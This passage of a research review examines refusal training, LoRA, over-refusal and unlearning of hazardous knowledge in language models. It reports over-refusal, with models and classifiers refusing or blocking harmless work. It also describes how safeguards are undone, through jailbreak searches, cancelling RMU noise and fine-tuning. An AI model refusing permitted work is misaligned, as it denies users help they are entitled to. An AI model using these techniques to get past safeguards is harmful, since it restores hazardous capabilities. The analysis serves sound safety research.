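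Training on refusals without a chain of thought can also weaken reasoning. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the harmless answers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B scored 64.1% on reasoning instead of 67.6%, and it was less safe. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilizes the model, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

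### Changing less of the model

The other suspect is the amount of the model that training changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the addition can act along at most $r$ directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal changes most layers along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, although earlier research suggests that refusal depends on only one or a few directions. They trained models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same data with $r=1$. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and reasoned almost as well as before. The 14-billion model did slightly worse on programming and the 8-billion model did slightly worse on AIME,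 while the 7-billion model improved.

They explain this with a simplified linear model, in which the old skill and the refusals use separate directions in the input. Training every weight on the refusals wipes out the old skill. If the refusals need rank $r_{\text{ft}}$ and the developer allows at least that much, the loss on the old skill after LoRA satisfies

$$L_{\text{base}} \le C\cdot\frac{r-r_{\text{ft}}}{d_{\text{base}}} + o(1), \qquad d_{\text{base}} = \frac{\lVert\Theta_{\text{base}}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Theta_{\text{base}}\rVert_2^2}$$

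$C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ is the matrix that performs the old skill, $d_{\text{base}}$ is roughly the number of directions the skill is spread over, and $o(1)$ is a small remainder. Suppose refusals need one direction and the developer allows 16. A skill spread over 118 directions then loses at most about 13% of $C$. The bound gives no useful limit for a skill concentrated in one or two directions.

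This theory predicts that LoRA protects complex skills better than simple ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the prediction by giving refusal training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training. LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off on instruction-following tests. That fits the theory, although the model is also much smaller than the others.

Lee and colleagues used LoRA for every method they compared. Across seven models, the change in average reasoning scores after DirectRefusal ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 1.9, far from the 31-point loss in *Safety Tax*. But some of these models kept their reasoning because they had barely learned to refuse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B lost less than one point, but it gave harmful answers to 82% of the plainly harmful questions in StrongReject before training and 83% after. The 8-billion-parameter version, which lost 4.7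 points, went from 54% to under 1%.

Combining the two remedies gave the best result. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on rewritten DirectRefusal data with a memory-saving form of LoRA. Its reasoning score rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, and it scored 98.7% on safety. It's unclear how much the rewriting contributed, because their comparison model, trained the same way on the original data, matched s1.1-7B before this training to the decimal on five of eight tests, including all three in the safety average. The comparison model apparently learned nothing, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman got good refusals from the original data with LoRA.

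Evidence also suggests that this kind of loss has little to do with safety. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning partly trained models on worked maths solutions lowered their scores on six tests unrelated to maths by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. Lee and colleagues saw something similar in safety training. Reinforcement learning made the smallest Qwen3 model safer and raised its reasoning average slightly, from 45.0% to 45.7%, although it took about seven times as long as their own method.

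The loss of reasoning ability therefore looks mostly avoidable for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Much of the 31-point loss came from training every weight intensively on very uniform data. At 32 billion parameters, the smallest loss among these results is still eight points, but Xie and colleagues trained all the weights in that run.

### Refusing harmless questions

Xie and colleagues trained the reasoning model s1.1-7B on just ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and its average safety score rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. They conclude that the model already knew what was harmful and that training only activated this knowledge. But its score on XSTest, which tests whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 100% to between 30% and 52%. This suggests that the ten examples taught the model to refuse without teaching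 it which requests to refuse.

Over-refusal after training on the full STAR-1 dataset varies widely between experiments. *STAR-S* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that the over-refusal rate on XSTest rose only from 10.4% to 14.4% in a 14-billion-parameter model. In s1.1-7B, the rate rose from 0% to about 50%.

| Measured by | Model | Over-refusal before (%) | After STAR-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
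| Lee and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.4 | 12.0 |
| *STAR-S* | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10.4 | 14.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 0.0 | 50.8 |

Over-refusal rates differ partly because of how refusals are scored. The figures from Xie and colleagues are 100 minus a score defined in *STAR-1* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, and that score counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. The rates also depend on how much a model learned from the training. After STAR-1 training, Lee and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had an over-refusal rate of only 2.4%, but it still gave harmful answers to 48% of the StrongReject requests, down from 64%. When they instead trained it with SafePath, which has the model begin its reasoning with a reminder to think about safety, it refused no harmless questions but was no safer on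 StrongReject than before training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, STAR-1 cut harmful answers from 54% to 3.5%, but over-refusal rose to 12%.

An over-refusal rate therefore means little without the refusal rate for harmful requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off between two other methods. R2D protects well but refuses many more harmless requests than SafeChain, which protects poorly.

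LoRA does not solve this problem. LoRA training with DirectRefusal left Qwen3-8B's reasoning intact, but the model refused 37.6% of the harmless XSTest questions, and the smallest Qwen3 model refused 83.6%. Adding harmless examples seems to help more. Xie and colleagues' model scored 81% on XSTest after training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless examples, compared with 44% after training on ten harmful examples alone. *STAR-1* proposes a similar fix, in which a language model rewrites each of the 1,000 harmful requests as a similar but harmless one, which the reasoning model is then trained to answer. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on self-written refusals and harmless answers kept over-refusal between 0.4% and 6.4% and made all seven models safer.

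### Models in public use

Companies report much lower rates for the models they sell. In August 2025, Anthropic reported over-refusal rates of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Claude Opus 4. It tested them on its own harmless requests, so these rates aren't comparable with XSTest scores. Refusal rates for finished models also don't measure how well the models reasoned before safety training.

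In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, rather than simply to answer or refuse. OpenAI reports that this made the model safer and substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse.

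Much of the loss in usefulness now comes from separate classifiers that monitor the conversation and intervene on risky topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as versions of one model with identical weights. The model itself rarely over-refuses, but the classifiers around Fable, the public version, still block some harmless work. The software blogger paddo points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable scores 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because of cybersecurity safeguards.

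As with unlearning, the average doesn't show which subjects are affected most. When Anthropic launched the previous version, Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing company Vals AI found that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. Unlike a loss from fine-tuning, this one is reversible. Anthropic lets vetted biologists and security teams use the same weights with fewer safeguards.

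## Whether the hazardous knowledge was removed or only suppressed

A one-point loss on MMLU is a small drawback if the model has lost the hazardous knowledge. It is harder to justify if the model still has the knowledge and a little more training brings it back, because the developer has then given up ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security for a safeguard that may not last. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), distinguishes methods that aim to remove knowledge from the model's weights from those that aim to suppress it, which leaves it in the weights but keeps it out of the answers. The survey classes RMU as suppression.

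One paper defines ideal unlearning as producing a model whose outputs match those of a model trained from the start without the unwanted text. It reports no known theory that guarantees this for a language model, and no conclusive test for it.

### The evidence that RMU removes knowledge

Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that RMU does more than hide hazardous knowledge. The unlearned models scored close to chance on WMDP, but a model can contain knowledge that its answers don't show, so they also used linear probes to look for the right answers in the activations. They trained the probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks against the original and unlearned versions of Yi-34B, using one question from each subject. The search succeeded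 against the original within 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

Two questions are weak evidence. A more basic problem is that the probes read activations, which RMU deliberately scrambles on hazardous text. RMU changes the weights in only three layers, so most of the places where the model might store the knowledge are unchanged. A probe could therefore score near chance whether the knowledge was gone or the model couldn't access it.

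Li and colleagues had the same worry, writing that "RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because they had changed so few layers. To check, they applied the first release of their method, which they later simplified into RMU, to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr. They then fine-tuned the model on cybersecurity text, and its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. They concluded that the method doesn't protect models whose weights are public. But the result doesn't show whether the knowledge had been removed, since text about hacking can also teach a model things it never knew.

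### Noise on top of the knowledge

Later in 2024, a few researchers spent several days looking inside the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released. They described the oversized activations that RMU produces on hazardous prompts as junk flooding the model's internal state. When they cancelled most of the junk, the model wrote coherent sentences about hazardous topics again. It also regained about 71% of the biology score it had lost to RMU, and about 45% of the lost cybersecurity score.

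Much of the knowledge therefore seemed to be intact, but some of it remained inaccessible. When asked about drug resistance in influenza, the original model answered correctly, while the RMU model produced little except line breaks. After the researchers cancelled the noise, the RMU model answered fluently but incorrectly. They suspect that RMU turned some neurons that had supplied knowledge into sources of noise, which would destroy their original contribution. Their first attempts to confirm this were inconclusive.

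The 71% may also overstate how much biology the model recovered. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. By Li and colleagues' published scores, regaining 71% of the loss would take Zephyr from 31% to about 54%. A model that could make sense of the options again, but had recovered no biology, might make much of that gain by picking the longest answer.

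One of the WMDP authors replied that the paper was mostly about models served through an API, which lets customers send requests without giving them access to the weights. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning is done. The same author wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal, and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better name.

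One of the researchers who had looked inside the model argued that refusal training is shallower than unlearning or circuit breaking. In this view, refusal works like a classifier in front of a model that keeps all its abilities, so a jailbreak only has to get past the classifier. Unlearning and circuit breaking interfere with the model's ability to produce the harmful answer even when the classifier fails. By that standard, RMU is deeper than refusal training, even if much of the knowledge survives.

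Suppression of this kind may be enough for a model behind an API. Ren and colleagues argue similarly that a developer can settle for suppression if the model doesn't reproduce the knowledge under the conditions in which people will use it. But some methods may not suppress the knowledge well enough even for an API. In a case study in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, a model that had unlearned with preference optimisation had lost particular wordings of the biology material but kept the knowledge behind them. Anyone who publishes a model's weights needs much more than suppression, because users can then change the model however they like.

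### Recovery after unrelated training

Training on an unrelated subject can't supply the missing facts, so it tests removal better than training on hacking text does. In a 2026 experiment, further training on mathematics raised the biology scores of all six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been unlearned, each with a different method. The RMU version rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, which is close to the original model's 73.2% and too high to be explained by picking the longest answer. Its MMLU score fell from 62.5 to 59.2. Mathematics contains no virology, so most of what the model needed to answer the questions must have been in its weights already.

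The other results were less clear. One of the six models was so badly damaged that it had scored at chance on MMLU, and training raised that score by 30 points too, so its biology gain probably reflects a general repair. A general repair can't easily explain the gains of the other five models, which ranged from 5 to 41 points, but two of those models wrote incoherent text, so their higher scores are weak evidence of recovered knowledge. Doshi and Stickland had already found in 2024 that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the lost performance. In an adversarial study the same year, Łucki and colleagues also concluded that current unlearning methods leave much of the knowledge recoverable.

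A higher score doesn't always mean that a model can use what it knows. The 2026 experiment also repeated the noise-cancelling test on RMU and a close variant, with a check of the reasoning the models wrote for questions they now got right. That reasoning supported the answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for the variant. In the rest, it contradicted the chosen answer, didn't support it or made no sense. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

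Multiple-choice scores can therefore overstate recovery as well as removal, but the recovered scores shouldn't be discounted too heavily. On questions that the same two models had answered correctly all along, their reasoning was coherent in only 60% to 63% of cases, so the damage from unlearning accounts for much of the incoherence. The samples were small, and all six models were versions of the same Llama model.

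### Leaving the text out of training

A developer can also filter text containing the hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data, the collection a model first learns from. This requires training a new model from scratch, so it doesn't help with an existing one. But the new model meets the definition of removal, because it never saw the text.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters this way in 2025. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the later part of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training did, and they saw no loss on general tests. However, they left all the biology subjects out of their general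 MMLU score, and they left virology out of their separate biology score because it overlaps with WMDP. RMU did much of its damage in virology, so these tests can't show whether filtering does less damage there.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found no significant drop on MMLU, code or prose when they filtered pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). But accuracy on WMDP questions fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's score above chance, whereas RMU removed more than 80% of the above-chance biology score in much stronger models. They did not test how well the effect of filtering survives fine-tuning.

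Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured both the loss of general ability and the durability of the removal. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject a developer would want to keep. The table gives results for their largest model, with 1 billion parameters. The three middle columns show how much worse each model predicts text or correct answers than an unfiltered model, which was trained on everything. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one at predicting medical papers.

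| Method | General text | Biology answers | Medical answers | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Filtering single tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

Adding RMU to a filtered model damaged its medical answers the most, but the effect lasted only about one and a half times as long as that of filtering alone, and the loss on biology more than doubled. DETER also starts from filtered text, and every 50 training steps it takes one step that pushes the model away from predicting medical documents. The model then took 20 times as long to acquire the medical knowledge as it did with filtering alone, and it lost about half as much on biology as with RMU. In a model a ninth of the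 size, acquiring the knowledge took only three times as long as with filtering alone.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared filtering with RMU applied to an unfiltered model, again with medicine as the target. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, and undoing the strongest token filter took 13 times as much. RMU initially made the model worse at medical text, but most of that effect disappeared almost as soon as retraining began. Token filtering made the model slightly worse at biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

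Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a wider gap in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where they tried to keep biology out of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model unlearned with RMU caught up with an ordinary model after training on 13 million tokens of biology. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well needed 92 million.

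If RMU had removed the knowledge, an RMU model should take about as long to learn the subject as a model never trained on it. In both experiments the RMU model learned faster, which is good evidence that RMU mostly suppresses the knowledge. It is harder to say how much faster, because token counts can only be compared within a single set-up. Filtering kept models from learning the subject for 0.1 million tokens in one of these papers and 85 million in another. All of these models are also far smaller than the ones people use.

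Circuit breakers were no more durable than RMU. O'Brien and colleagues adapted them to suppress hazardous biology and found that ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect, so a company customising such a model could accidentally remove the safeguard. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not affect the filtered models. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breakers resisted.

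### The limits of filtering

Filters throw away useful text. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of the hazardous-biology classifier from O'Brien and colleagues at 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Filtering can also lead to over-refusal after refusal training. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else, the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed learned to distinguish the two well.

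Filtering also withholds the knowledge from everyone, including a vetted virology lab. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, by researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio, describes a method that avoids this. The researchers add a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject and let only that group learn from text on the subject. The developer can then delete the group from the public version and keep it for approved users. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as filtering, while an unlearning method applied after training "only suppressed the knowledge". The researchers measured this by how well the models predicted text, not by practical tasks, and Anthropic has not used the technique in any Claude model.

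OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for its 2025 open-weight model, according to the model card quoted by Fortune (2025). O'Brien worries that developers are treating filtering as a complete solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable. A filtered model can also still reason about hazardous material in its prompt. Circuit breakers helped with this problem in the 2025 experiments, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.
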